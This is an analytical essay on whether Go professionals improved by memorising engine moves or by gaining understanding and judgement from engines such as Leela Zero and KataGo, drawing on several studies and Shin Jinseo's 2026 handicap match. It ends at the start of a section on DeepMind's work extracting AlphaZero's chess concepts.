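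Any of the last six rows could explain the improvement, and the dates don't show which one does. Choi and colleagues date the change to February 2017, when an older program called Leela received a neural network similar to AlphaGo's, eight months before Leela Zero. They graded the first 30 moves of 24,973 games played by 1,241 professionals from 2015 to 2019. The average loss was 2.47 points per move before the update and 0.756 points lower afterwards, a fall of about 30% that began immediately.

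Leela also gave win rates, so the earlier date is compatible with the idea that evaluations help. But it means some professionals already had evaluations during the period that Shin and colleagues treat as AlphaGo's alone. DeepMind also released its 50 self-play games in that period, only five months before Leela Zero came out, and players may have needed that long to absorb them.

Access to a Go program helps professionals only if the program plays well enough to learn from. Choi and colleagues also looked at Crazy Stone, a 2015 program rated just below 2,000 when the best humans were rated around 3,800. Professionals could practise against it as often as they liked, but their moves did not improve.

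The writer Henrik Karlsson doubts that players learned from the engine's reasoning at all. From reading online forums, he got the impression that people who use Lizzie mostly look for the moves where their win rate suddenly drops and pay little attention to the rest. He suggests that open engines worked because they gave players a very large number of examples of how an engine plays. On this view, reasons may have held professionals back. Humans simplify the calculation with rules of thumb they can explain, while engines calculate what happens in the particular position without such rules. A player who studies enough engine play might pick up its preferences without an explanation.

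The amount of material certainly changed enormously. But Karlsson's evidence comes from forums full of amateurs, and a fairly strong amateur who commented on the essay objects that top players study differently. In the commenter's example, the engine proposes a move, X, and a strong player sees an obvious reply, Y, that seems to refute it. In the engine's continuation, however, the opponent instead plays Z, which gives something up. So the player enters X and Y by hand, lets the engine continue, and discovers that Y fails because of one particular stone nearby. The player now knows what to look for the next time X comes up.

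This is the refutation test, with the engine supplying the answer. The player ends up with a reason, although the engine outputs no explanation. Players could learn this from AlphaGo's games only if somebody happened to play Y. The commenter adds that the method works only for players strong enough to judge the answers they get. They also say it doesn't contradict Karlsson, because working through the variations exposes the player to many examples. I find this the most plausible account of how evaluations could lead to understanding, but it describes one person's experience.

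Top professionals give different accounts of learning from engines. In an interview that Choi and colleagues quote, Shin Jinseo recalls that players used to replay their games together and discuss which moves were errors. He thinks engines made this almost meaningless, because a drop in win probability from 60% to 40% marks an error and a drop from 80% to 20% a critical mistake. This resembles Karlsson's description of people hunting for drops, although finding the mistake may be only the start of the study. Ke Jie, a former world champion who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, describes something closer to rote imitation. In the South China Morning Post's *Can’t beat the machine?*, he compares training to preparing for an exam, with players trying to memorise the engine's "model answers".

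Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by giving one group of players thousands of engine games without evaluations and another group the engine itself, for the same study time. If Karlsson is right, the two groups should improve about equally. If questioning the engine matters, the second group should do better, especially against moves like Y.

### Copying and understanding in the results

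Win-rate loss doesn't distinguish copying from understanding, so a player can improve her score by copying an engine without learning anything. The 2020 version includes a clear example. In September 2020, a 13-year-old professional secretly used an engine in an online tournament game against a top player and confessed two months later. Her average loss over her first 50 moves in that game was 1.02 points, compared with 2.35 in her other 51 professional games.

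Leela Zero was also used both to train the players and to grade their moves, so a player who had learned to play the kinds of moves it favors would get a better grade for that alone. But the grades can't reflect only this imitation, because they track winning. In the same data, winners lost an average of 3.43 points per move and losers 3.88.

Choi and colleagues also found that professionals played the engine's first choice more often after February 2017, especially those under 27. Relative to older players, the younger group's rate of matching the first choice rose by 3.1 percentage points, but its rate of choosing any of the engine's top five moves rose by only 1.8. Choi and colleagues infer that players prefer to learn the best move. A player who understood the position would often accept a second choice that is nearly as good, so this looks a little more like copying than understanding.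 The evidence is weak, however, because professionals presumably chose one of the top five moves quite often already and had less room to improve.

The stage of the game at which players improved is more informative. Lizzie shows as much about the 150th move as about the tenth, so if seeing evaluations gave players a general understanding of Go, their later moves should have improved too. They also had more time for those moves. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) found that professionals now spend less time on the standard corner sequences and more on the later parts of the game.

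Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?*, offer a simple explanation for why the gains stay near the start of the game. A professional who plays 100 practice games against an engine will see similar opening moves in all of them, but will meet any particular later position only once. Memorising needs repetition, so this explanation fits rote imitation well. It is also compatible with understanding, because a reason is easier to grasp after several examples. The pattern is also somewhat hard to reconcile with Karlsson's account, since seeing many examples ought to sharpen a player's sense of middlegame positions as well.

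The measure may have missed some improvement in later play. Leela Zero uses Chinese rules for the points White gets for moving second, but the Korean games used other rules, so its grades are inaccurate near the end of a game. If better openings also leave games closer, the same mistake later on will lower a player's win rate more than it used to.

Engines seem to have changed professionals' middlegame play, even if they didn't make it more accurate. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, used KataGo to measure how strongly the fates of different groups and areas on the board depend on one another. In professional games from 1980 to 2026, this dependence peaks in the middlegame, and it has been higher since 2016 than before. Professionals now leave more of the board unsettled, as engines do. But the increase began around 2008,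 so strong engines can't be its only cause.

The gains also extend further into the game than whole-board memorisation easily explains. By the 80th stone, two professionals are almost certainly in a position that neither has studied, though they may still be playing a memorised sequence in one corner or benefiting from good play earlier in the game. To find out how much of the improvement comes from memory, researchers have to look at the moves that differ from the engine's, as Shin and other colleagues later did in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023).

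## Whether memorisation explains the stronger openings of Go professionals

The simplest explanation for professionals' better openings is that they remember the moves engines play. The memorisation hypothesis is the stronger claim that memory accounts for all of the improvement. Four researchers tested this hypothesis in 2023 and rejected it. A competitive Go player has since argued that none of their tests could detect the kind of memorising that Go players do. This objection is sound against most of the tests, but it gives weaker support to the claim that professionals learned only moves.

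### Seventy years of professional openings

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, by Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim, Bas van Opheusden and Thomas Griffiths, analyses more than 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021. It covers only the first 60 moves of each game because the gains in the 2021 study, which Shin and Kim also worked on, lay near the start. For each move, KataGo simulated 10,000 continuations and rated both its own preferred move and the one the human had played.

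Shin's team scored moves with a Decision Quality Index, which is 100 minus the win-rate loss, so a player who chooses KataGo's move scores 100. They took each player's median score for each year and estimated how scores differed between years, adjusting for each player's usual level.

The scores stay almost level for 66 years and then climb steeply after 2016 and 2017. Shin's team had expected some progress before then. Professionals in 2015 could look up far more games than those in 1950, yet their openings were about equally good by KataGo's evaluation.

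Professionals also had plenty to copy before engines arrived. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) describes how Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, criticised the eighth move of a particular opening in 1996. The move had been gaining popularity and had a respectable win rate, but it vanished from professional play soon afterwards. Professionals were already used to copying openings on somebody's authority, and after 2016 they could copy engines, which were almost always right. The memorisation hypothesis therefore predicts a level line followed by a steep rise, but we would see the same pattern if engines had taught players to think better.

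### Moves nobody had played before

Shin's team suspected that engines helped by leading players to try new moves. To measure novelty, they borrowed a definition from chess, in which the novel move is the first one that makes a game's sequence of moves different from every earlier game in the collection. If the first nine moves match an earlier game but the first ten match none, the tenth is the novel move. The Novelty Index is 60 minus the number of that move, so this game scores 50, and a game with an earlier novel move scores higher.

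The index tends to fall over time, because every game that people play adds sequences to the record, but it rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. Beheim found a much smaller change in 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024, and concluded that engines disrupted the choice of opening moves only modestly and briefly. The two results are compatible, since Beheim looks mainly at the first two moves of a game. Professionals can start in the usual corners and play a sequence that isn't in the record a few moves later.

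To relate novelty to quality, Shin's team estimated how a move's score depends on whether it was played after the engines arrived, whether it was the novel move of its game, and whether it was both, controlling for the player and the move number. The results below are in percentage points of win rate, compared with non-novel moves before the engines.

| | Before engines | After engines | Improvement |
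|---|---|---|---|
| Novel move | −0.61 | +0.50 | 1.11 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 | 0.60 |

Novel moves improved almost twice as much as other moves. They used to be 0.61 points worse than the others and are now about 0.09 points worse. Scientific American's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* reported that new moves now contribute more to decision quality than known ones. This is true of how much the moves improved, but new moves are still slightly worse than known ones.

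Each game has only one novel move by this definition, and about 59 others among its first 60. The novel move gained 1.1 points per game and the others together gained about 35 (59 × 0.60), so novel moves account directly for only about 3% of the improvement. They could matter more indirectly if they lead to positions that players handle better. Shin's team leave open whether novelty caused the better decisions, although the title of their paper suggests that it did. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites the study for the stronger claim that players improved by breaking away from traditional strategies.

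### How Shin's team tested for memorisation

Copying engines could produce both results, since engine moves are good and many had not appeared in recorded human games. Shin's team therefore looked for improvement where they thought memory could not help.

Researchers first removed every move that matched KataGo's first choice, about 40% of the total, and studied the rest. Players who remember the engine's move will play it, so if memory explained everything, the remaining moves should be no better than before. But these moves also improved after 2016, by a similar amount.

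This test has a statistical flaw, because memorisation alone can make the moves that differ from the engine's look better. Suppose a professional plays 100 opening moves, of which 40 match KataGo's, 30 lose one point and 30 lose five. The 60 moves that differ lose three points on average. The player then memorises KataGo's move in ten of the positions where they lost five points. Those ten moves now match and drop out of the test, and the other 50 lose only 2.6 points on average ((30 × 1 + 20 × 5) / 50). With medians, which Shin's team used, the apparent improvement would be even larger. Professionals did match engines more often after 2017, as Choi and colleagues found, so some of the measured improvement must come from this effect. How much depends on how many matches players gained and on which moves those matches replaced.

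For the second test, Shin's team split the first 60 moves into blocks of ten. More than half of all novel moves come before move 10, and by move 21, 99% of games differ from every earlier game on record. The team reasoned that a player at move 30 faces a board nobody has seen before and so cannot have memorised the right answer. If professionals only remembered moves, the gains should be limited to roughly the first 20 moves, but the team found gains up to move 50.

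The third test measures how well players respond when an opponent departs from the engine's preferred moves. In the team's example, Black and White each open with the move KataGo would choose, but Black then plays a second move that KataGo would not. White's reply counts for the test because a memorised sequence of best moves would not include it. These replies also improved after 2016.

The last two tests concern novelty. Shin's team looked only at novel moves that differed from KataGo's choice and found that these too came earlier in the game after 2016. They then generated 600,000 moves from games between engines and added them to the record, dated just before the engines arrived. If professionals had learned their new sequences from engines, many of those sequences would no longer have counted as new, but the rise in novelty hardly changed.

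Shin's team concluded that memorisation cannot be the only explanation. They don't claim that it plays no part.

### Memorising one corner at a time

Ashe Vazquez Nuñez, a competitive Go player writing as tuesdaybornwhale, objects in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* that the tests treat Go as if it were chess. In chess, a piece on one side of the board often matters on the other, so players memorise whole positions. Early in a game of Go, the players take the corners and sides while the centre stays empty, and what happens in one corner has little effect on the others. Go players therefore memorise joseki and other local patterns, and hardly any memorise whole-board positions.

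A board position can thus be new even when the players memorised every move in it. In a practice game that Vazquez Nuñez describes, the position became new on move 7, according to a database of 80,000 games. By move 36, both players had still made only moves they had memorised for that part of the board.

As a rough calculation, suppose a player knows by heart 20 sequences that can occur in any corner. One sequence in each of the four corners gives 20⁴, or 160,000, combinations, which is more than the number of games in Beheim's four centuries of records. Almost every game will therefore produce a position that nobody has seen, even though the player has learned only 20 sequences.

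The second test therefore provides little evidence about memory, since players can rehearse move 30 as thoroughly as move 10. The test with the engine games has the same problem. At 60 moves per game, 600,000 moves make 10,000 games, which could cover at most about 6% of the 160,000 combinations. A professional could copy a new engine sequence exactly in one corner, and the whole board would still count as new.

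Vazquez Nuñez also points out that early in the game there are almost always more than ten moves that engines and humans like about equally well. Professionals know most of them, so an opponent who plays KataGo's third choice does not surprise them. This weakens the third test, and so does the early timing of the deviations. If players match KataGo's first choice 40% of the time from the start, an opponent's first three moves would all match in about 6% of games (0.4³). In the other 94%, the opponent would deviate by the sixth stone, so most of the replies in the test would be among the first seven moves, on an almost empty board.

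Cerioli and colleagues cite earlier research that found professionals converging on fewer patterns since engines arrived, which also fits with local memorisation. Combining fewer patterns in new ways would make whole-board positions more novel but play in each corner less novel.

The tests can't rule out memorisation, but they don't show that it caused the improvement. Vazquez Nuñez relies on personal experience and one illustrative game, and professionals may prepare differently. Even someone who has memorised 20 sequences has to choose one that suits the stones in the neighbouring corners, and memorising the sequences doesn't settle that choice. Similarly, Ryle's chess player knows every maxim but still has to see which one applies. Vazquez Nuñez estimates that a typical tournament game requires five to ten real decisions before move 60. A player makes about 30 moves by then, so between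 a sixth and a third of them would be real decisions. Some of the improvement could come from these decisions.

A better test would use the same records but count novelty in each corner separately. Researchers would look for moves that are new in their corner, do not appear in engine games, and lose at least five percentage points of win rate. They would then compare how well opponents replied before and after 2016, in positions of similar difficulty. A player who has only memorised the sequence has no prepared answer to such a move. If the replies had improved as much as other moves, memorisation would be a poor explanation for the stronger openings.

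### Where the gains stop

Vazquez Nuñez's third argument is that professionals have not improved in the later fights that decide the game. On this reading of the data, they play better only in the first 60 moves of a game that usually lasts about 240, and little is settled by then. If players understood the engine's patterns, Vazquez Nuñez argues, they would use them to play those fights better.

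The 2023 paper's cut-off at move 60 seems too early. In a footnote, Shin's team cite the 2021 study and say they stopped there because learning from engines appears concentrated in moves 1 to 60. But the "first 50 moves" in the 2021 study are each player's own moves, so the gains it found extend to about the 100th stone. The 2023 paper counts both players' stones, so its data end about 40 stones before those gains do.

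Those 40 stones matter for the argument about corners because, by Cerioli and colleagues' measure, the parts of the board depend on one another most around the 90th stone. A player who is improving at that stage can't rely only on patterns that ignore the rest of the board, though a good opening may still help.

The two studies partly disagree. The 2023 study by Shin's team reports gains up to move 50 and none for moves 51 to 60, while the 2021 study shows gains well beyond that. The difference may arise because the 2021 study used averages and the 2023 study used medians. If professionals mainly learned to avoid a few large mistakes after move 50, their average would improve but their median would hardly change. The studies also used different games and engines.

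Vazquez Nuñez is more convincing in arguing that the early gains are worth little. On an empty board, Vazquez Nuñez's engine gives White a 60% win rate with 7.5 points of compensation for moving second, and 44% with 6.5 points, so one point of territory is worth about 16 percentage points of win rate when the game is close. According to Choi and colleagues, professionals' win-rate loss fell by 0.756 percentage points per move over a player's first 15 moves. This adds up to about 11 percentage points, or roughly 0.7 points of territory. In the professional games since 2016 that Cerioli and colleagues studied, the median lead at the end was 12.4 points.

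The 2021 study found the largest win-rate losses between a player's 31st and 60th moves, which seems to contradict the claim that the opening is easy. Vazquez Nuñez replies that win-rate loss exaggerates early mistakes compared with late ones, because the same mistake lowers the win rate less once a game is nearly decided. Vazquez Nuñez acknowledges that this bias matters less when comparing the same stage of the game in different years.

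The lack of later gains doesn't show that players failed to understand what they learned. Openings may be where engine knowledge is easiest for humans to absorb. Similar positions come up more often there, and a player can often explain a move in a few words, for example that a stone in another corner already makes the usual extension unnecessary. In the middlegame, the engine's choice may depend on reading out dozens of variations that no human could check during a game. Understanding a joseki may not help a player win more fights in the centre, just as understanding the bishop sacrifice on h7 in chess does not improve a player's rook endings.

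Choi and colleagues offer a different explanation. Early in the game, players have the most possible moves and can't work out where they lead, so they used to rely on conventions, which engines could correct. Later there are fewer options and players can judge them more easily. But if judging moves became easier as the board filled up, professionals should lose less per move in the middlegame than in the opening, and the 2021 study found the opposite. By the same measure that showed the gains in the opening, professionals had the most room to improve in the middlegame.

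The lack of gains later in the game is good evidence that engines did not give professionals a much better general understanding of Go, but it doesn't show whether they understand the openings they now play.

### What younger players gained over older ones

Choi and colleagues analysed the first 30 moves of each game, 749,190 moves in all, as well as longer stretches of play. They expected professionals under 27 to take up engines more than older ones, and the younger players did improve more. Their extra improvement was 0.203 percentage points per move over the first 30 moves of a game, but only 0.050 over the first 180.

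Younger players also showed extra improvement after move 30, although the average over all 180 moves is smaller. That average includes the first 30 moves, so with no extra improvement after move 30 it would be 0.203 × 30/180, or 0.034. The actual figure is higher. Multiplying each average by its number of moves, then subtracting the 30-move total from the 180-move total, gives the total extra improvement after move 30.

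| Moves of the game | Moves per player | Extra gain per move | Extra gain in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 30 | 15 | 0.203 | 3.05 |
| 1 to 180 | 90 | 0.050 | 4.50 |
| 31 to 180 (the difference) | 75 | 0.019 | 1.45 |

After move 30, younger players still gained about 0.02 points per move more than older ones. That is a tenth of the early effect, but there are five times as many later moves, so they account for about a third of the total difference.

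The remainder could be sampling error. Even the estimate for the first 30 moves has a standard error of 0.031, which is larger than the whole later effect. The calculation also doesn't show where after move 30 the gains fall. If they all came between moves 31 and 60, they would average about 0.10 points per move, which would fit Vazquez Nuñez's account well. If they were spread over moves 31 to 100, they would average about 0.04 points per move, which would agree better with the 2021 study.

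The comparison also has two problems. Some games end before move 180, so the later moves in the longer window come from fewer games. The older players learned from engines too, so the figures leave out any gains the two groups shared. If everyone had improved equally in the middlegame, this method would show no effect there.

Choi and colleagues also found that the improvement was largest when two younger players met and smallest when two older ones did. They take this as evidence of learning from engines, since games between younger players most resemble the play that both have studied. But the memorisation hypothesis predicts the same pattern, because two players who know the same sequence both stay in it and get good grades for longer. Players who understood the sequence should also do well against someone who departs from it. They might still lose more per move in such games, because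 a bad move by the opponent can lead to a position that is harder to play.

Game results give slightly more support to the idea that younger players learned something beyond openings. Younger players won 53.1% of their games against older players in 2015 and 2016, and 58.5% from 2017 to 2019. After allowing for differences in ranking and other factors, Choi and colleagues estimate that younger players' chances of winning rose by 2.4 percentage points. When they also allow for the quality of the first 30 moves, the estimate falls only to 1.8 points. Most of the extra wins therefore came from something other than better openings. Younger players may have learned to fight better from engines, but they were also at an age when players improve anyway, while some of their opponents were getting worse.

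### Evidence from the middlegame

The direct way to settle the matter would be to compare how much territory middlegame moves lost before and after 2016. Cerioli and colleagues come close to this comparison. They used KataGo to find errors, meaning moves that lose more than three points of territory, in professional games since 2016. They counted only positions in which both sides still had at least a 10% chance of winning, because players who are far ahead often give up points to play safely.

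In these positions, professionals make almost no errors in the first 40 moves. Their error rate rises to 5 to 10% between about moves 80 and 150, and approaches 15% late in the game. At 5 to 10%, the two players together would make about four to seven errors in those 70 moves, each worth more than the whole improvement in the opening. Engines from computer tournaments made errors on about 2% of their moves in such positions, compared with 4.4% for the professionals over the first 200 moves.

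These figures support Vazquez Nuñez's view of where games are decided. They don't show whether professionals have improved there, because Cerioli and colleagues did not grade the errors of earlier players. They suggest that humans have learned to play more complex positions but still play them less well than engines do. If so, a professional who makes as many errors as before, but in harder positions, has improved, and an error count would not show it.

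Shin Jinseo's 2026 handicap match against KataGo is the most striking middlegame evidence for a single player. In an interview with Lantz in *go lives*, Nate Morse was especially impressed that Shin fought the engine in the late middlegame of the second game and still won. Shin won the third game by 11.5 points after starting with an advantage of about 18.5 points from his two extra stones, so he lost only about seven points to the engine over the whole game. But he is the best player in the world, and nobody played such a match against an engine of this strength before 2016, so there is no earlier result to compare it with.

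Researchers could use existing games to make the comparison for professionals in general. The collection that Cerioli and colleagues used goes back to 1980, and KataGo can grade those games in the same way. Cerioli and colleagues could allow for the greater complexity of recent positions by using their existing measure to compare moves from equally complex positions.

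## Judgement that players gain from engines but cannot explain

Professionals can't play the middlegame from memory, because almost every position is new. Much of their skill there is reading, the Go term for working out in one's head how a sequence of moves will go. But nobody can read every line to the end of the game. David Wu, who created KataGo, explains in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that players rely on experience and "make fine judgment calls about what seems best in the position". Engines may have improved this judgement without giving players any reasons.

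### How an engine tunes a player's judgement

Before engines, professionals corrected their judgement mostly by learning from their wins and losses and from stronger players. A result comes after more than 200 moves and doesn't show which of them were bad. If everybody overrates the same opening move, nobody loses more often for playing it, and the mistake can last for generations. An engine rates every move, so reviewing one game with it gives a professional about 108 corrections instead of the single one the result gave.

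The player looks at a position, picks a move and guesses how good it is, then checks the engine's choice and evaluation. If the guess was wrong, the player will rate that kind of move a little higher or lower next time. For example, Michelle Kim writes in MIT Technology Review's *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think* (2026) that Go players used to consider an early invasion of the corner unfavorable. Suppose a player feels that such an invasion loses three points and KataGo rates it as losing nothing. If each correction removes a tenth of the remaining error, the player's estimate is off by about 1.4 points after seven corrections and by less than 0.4 after twenty. Real learning is less regular, but the player can end up with an accurate sense of what the invasion is worth without knowing why.

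Unlike a memorised move, this sense of good moves also works in positions the player has never seen. The player reacts to features that the new position shares with many old ones, but can't say which features mattered. KataGo's neural network does something similar before the search begins. Morse answered that it was "all vibes" when Lantz asked whether the network was secretly reading ahead.

Players can also learn reasons from the same study session. The amateur who commented on Karlsson's essay enters refutations by hand to find out why they fail, but thinks this learning could be mostly training in pattern recognition, with the refutations serving as concentrated examples.

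Trained judgement can become unreliable without the player noticing. In chess, someone who had practised the bishop sacrifice on h7 only with White's other bishop on c1 might feel just as confident when that bishop was missing, unless they knew what it was for. A Go player who has learned to judge positions as KataGo does may also aim for positions that only KataGo can handle.

### What professionals say about their intuition

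Kim Chae-young, one of the world's top female Go players, learned the game from her father, who was also a professional. She told Michelle Kim that she needed time to abandon everything she had learned, because her intuition "turned out to be wrong". Her screen shows KataGo's winning chances for each move but no explanations. She says learning from it is "less about rationally thinking through each move, but more about developing a gut feeling".

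This is close to a definition of trained judgement, but a gut feeling only counts as that if it is reliable, and an interview can't establish reliability. Her old intuition presumably felt trustworthy too, until an engine contradicted it. Researchers could test intuitions like her new one by showing professionals unfamiliar middlegame positions for a few seconds, which is too short to read far ahead. They would grade the chosen moves with an engine and then ask the players what would make each move fail. Players with trained judgement should choose good moves but struggle to answer.

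Better results after years of engine study wouldn't be enough to show that a player's judgement had improved, because engines can help players in other ways. Kim Chae-young says top male players used to seem invincible to her. After she analysed their games with an engine, she knew they made mistakes, and this "broke the psychological barrier". In 2024 she won the postseason playoffs of the Korean Go League as the only woman in the tournament.

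Every morning Shin Jinseo opens KataGo, follows the blue spot that marks its recommended move, and rearranges the stones to try to understand the move. "I constantly think about why AI chose a move," he says. According to a 2022 Korean Baduk League study cited by Michelle Kim, Shin's moves match the engine's 37.5% of the time, compared with an average of 28.5% for all players.

Over 108 moves, that difference is about ten extra matches per game. Some of the ten could be memorised opening moves, and Shin could have found others by reading ahead. His match rate in middlegame positions with several plausible moves would be more informative, because memory helps little there. In his autobiography, quoted in Go Magic's *Learning from Pro autobiographies #4*, Shin treats matching the engine as the minimum. He writes that the blue spot is merely the correct move, and that real study with AI means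 "imagining and calculating moves that go beyond those recommendations".

Experts disagree about how much of what players learn from engines they can put into words. Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go at Myongji University in South Korea, told Michelle Kim that top players can emulate engine moves but "haven't yet been able to deduce the general principles behind AI moves". Morse thinks that opening study now depends more on principles taken from engines than on exact sequences, and that a player who knows the principles can outplay an opponent without knowing the full sequence, though he says he doesn't know very well how top professionals study.

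Nam and Morse may be talking about different things. Morse's lesson that a player can leave almost any joseki unfinished for a bigger move elsewhere is useful, but it doesn't include a way to compare the two moves, which players may have to do by feel.

### Why professionals now play the same corner patterns

Records of corner play seem to support the idea that stronger players benefit more from engines. Choi and colleagues, who found that professionals now play the standard corner sequences faster, also studied which sequences they choose. Their data cover nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021. They defined a pattern as the first eight alternating moves in one quarter of the board, and counted only the first such exchange in each game because stones already on the board influence later exchanges.

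They compared play before and after February 2017, when the first strong public engine came out.

| Share of all patterns played | Before engines | After engines |
|---|---|---|
| Four commonest patterns | 8–13% | up to 37% |
| Commonest pattern of the engine era | about 0% | up to 18.7% |
| Ten commonest patterns of 2021, strongest tenth of players | 4.0% (2003) | 66.8% (2021) |
| Ten commonest patterns of 2021, weakest tenth of players | 2.5% (2003) | 52.6% (2021) |

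Choi and colleagues also calculated the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to measure market concentration. Here it is the sum of the squares of each pattern's share of players' choices. If players chose equally often among N patterns, it would be N × (1/N)², or 1/N. The index rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, as if players had gone from choosing equally among 200 patterns to choosing equally among 20.

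The weakest professionals also converged, but less. Choi and colleagues attribute the gap to what they call absorptive capacity. The engine shows that a pattern is good without explaining why, and stronger players are better at working out what the moves mean and how to continue.

The patterns are short, which supports this explanation. Each player makes only four of the eight moves, so even the weakest professionals could easily memorise the ten most common patterns. If copying were enough, they could have copied as much as the strongest did. A player who doesn't know how to handle the resulting position has a good reason to avoid the pattern, even if the engine rates it highly.

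But stronger players might also use more engine patterns because they spend more time with engines. Age could matter too, since Choi and colleagues found in their other paper that younger professionals moved further towards the engine's first choice.

Players may have converged on a few corner patterns by copying. Understanding could explain the convergence if only one pattern were good, but Vazquez Nuñez, the competitive player who disputes the opening gains, says that engines and humans usually like more than ten early moves about equally well. Players who understood all of these moves would have little reason to play so few patterns. They might still do it to save work, because it's easier to study the continuations of ten patterns than of two hundred.

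The faster play in the corners doesn't show which explanation is correct either, because a player can move at once whether they remember the move or simply feel that it is right.

The moves players make after the pattern would be better evidence than their choice of pattern. Choi and colleagues measured which patterns players chose, and acknowledge that counting patterns may miss qualitative aspects of how people think. Researchers could grade the next ten moves in the same corner, especially where the opponent departs from the usual continuation, and compare each group's improvement there with its improvement elsewhere. If the strongest players had gained more than the weakest on this measure, they would probably have absorbed something beyond the eight moves. If both groups had gained equally, copying would be enough to explain the patterns.

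### Shin Jinseo's match against KataGo

Shin's match against KataGo in Seoul in July 2026 further shows how he used his engine study. White got only half a point of compensation, and Morse puts Shin's total head start, including the two handicap stones, at 18 to 18.5 points. Professionals usually lose even with this advantage. FineArt, another strong engine, wins about 90% of its casual games against them at the same handicap.

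Yangcheng Evening News (2026), in *The Third Go "Man-Machine War" Begins*, quotes Shin as saying that everything he had prepared for the first game came to nothing within two moves, and that he wanted to ask for a new game. He had hoped to lead by about 13 points in the middlegame and hold on until the endgame, but he avoided fights while his lead shrank. After a small slip on move 90, he had to kill a group of white stones in the centre, and he failed.

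Shin blames his state of mind. The game therefore shows that he couldn't use his judgement well after an unexpected move upset him, but not how good that judgement was without preparation.

In the second game, Shin steered KataGo into the long corner sequence whose answers he had learned from KataGo itself. Morse says that professionals who have studied this joseki for years still go wrong in it. KataGo cannot account for an opponent having memorised a sequence, so Shin lost no points in complications where a human normally would. The sequence also filled much of the board, which left KataGo less room to win back the points it had given away. Shin therefore needed more than memory, because he had to recognise that the sequence suited a player with a lead.

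He couldn't rely on memory in the later fight. According to Ilgan Sports's *'Shintelligence' Shin Jinseo Hits Back at the AI KataGo* (2026), he still led after move 150, and on move 160 he boldly cut KataGo's stones apart. This increased his lead but complicated the position, and KataGo counterattacked in the centre. Shin read his way through the fight and won by 4.5 points after 290 moves.

Morse thinks that Shin read better than KataGo in all three games and that KataGo was stronger because of its judgement. Shin might read two lines accurately and find that he is winning by about eight points in both, but be unable to tell which is better. KataGo is much better at that comparison. Most people would expect a computer's advantage to be in reading, and Morse's view is one expert's impression of three games in which KataGo had 20 seconds per move and Shin had five hours. If he is right, though,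 professionals have most to learn from engines about judgement, even though engines provide the least explanation of it.

Shin won the third game by avoiding fights and steadily building territory. Ilgan Sports's *'Human Beats AI'* (2026) reports that the engine's estimate of his win rate never fell below 99%. The high estimate is unsurprising, because an 18-point lead is almost decisive between engines. The first game presumably began with a similar estimate, and Shin lost it.

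His margin of 11.5 points is more informative. Morse saw no move in the game he would call a mistake. Shin deliberately gave up most of the points he lost, in small amounts, to make the position simpler. This policy is easy to explain, but it's much harder to sense that a safe move loses half a point and not three, and to know how many such moves a player can make without losing the lead.

KataGo estimates the score after every move, so Shin's daily practice gives him the kind of correction that would train this feeling. But professionals played safe with a lead long before engines, and the game doesn't show how much of Shin's skill at this came from KataGo.

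Shin himself gives engines less credit. He explained his two wins by saying "I Played My Own Go Rather Than Imitating AI", which E-Daily used as its headline (2026). That seems inconsistent with the fact that he had memorised a corner from KataGo, unless he meant the rest of the play. He may also have meant his attitude, since the first game went wrong when he started guessing what KataGo was doing.

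### How much three handicap games can show

Shin didn't outplay KataGo in either of the games he won. He started 18.5 points ahead and won the second game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5, so KataGo gained about 14 points on him in the second and 7 in the third. He seems to agree. Busan Ilbo's *"I Didn't Beat AI, but I'm Convinced I Narrowed the Gap"* (2026) takes its title from his remarks after the match.

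KataGo could also have been much stronger. It ran on four graphics cards and couldn't calculate while Shin was thinking. The organisers had left its handicap mode off. In this mode, KataGo uses a network that learned by playing against a copy of itself with fewer playouts, so it prefers aggressive moves that a weaker opponent will struggle to answer. Morse thinks KataGo might have won the second game in this mode. People who ran KataGo at home with more time and playouts found that it chose different moves in that game's fight.

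Three games are too few to estimate Shin's chance of winning a game with any precision. His two wins give a 95% confidence interval from about 9% to 99%. Even if his chance had been only 10% in each game, he would have won at least two of the three about 3% of the time. The match also can't show how much engine study added to his talent, because we can't compare him with how he would have played without it.

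The sponsors want to hold the match every year. According to Morse, next year's KataGo may be allowed to think on its opponent's time and use its handicap mode. Shin has said that he would like to try under worse conditions. In handicap mode, KataGo would probably avoid familiar sequences more often, so Shin would have to rely less on memory and more on reading and judgement.

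## Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to four grandmasters

Shin Jinseo works out for himself why KataGo prefers a move. Researchers at Google DeepMind tried to do part of that work for chess players. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), they describe searching AlphaZero's network for ideas that human players lack, picking chess positions to illustrate each idea, and testing whether four grandmasters could learn the ideas from these examples. Game records show only how players did after years of mixed study, but the researchers knew what they had taught and could test it on new positions straight away.

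AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, learned chess only by playing against itself. Like Go engines, it combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. Even so, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that they could read many human chess concepts from the numbers inside the network. Schut's team looked for what the machine knows and humans don't, which they write as M − H.

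### A concept as a direction in the network

A neural network processes a position in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called activations. One of the layers that Schut's team studied produces 16,384 activations, so we can treat each position as a point in a space with 16,384 dimensions. The team assumes that a concept is a direction in this space, and that positions with more of the concept lie further along it.

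A direction, v, is also a list of 16,384 numbers, one weight for each activation. A position's score for the concept is v·z, the sum of its activations, z, each multiplied by its weight. The method assumes that concepts lie along straight lines. Earlier research on many networks supports this assumption, but the method will miss any concept that AlphaZero stores in another way.

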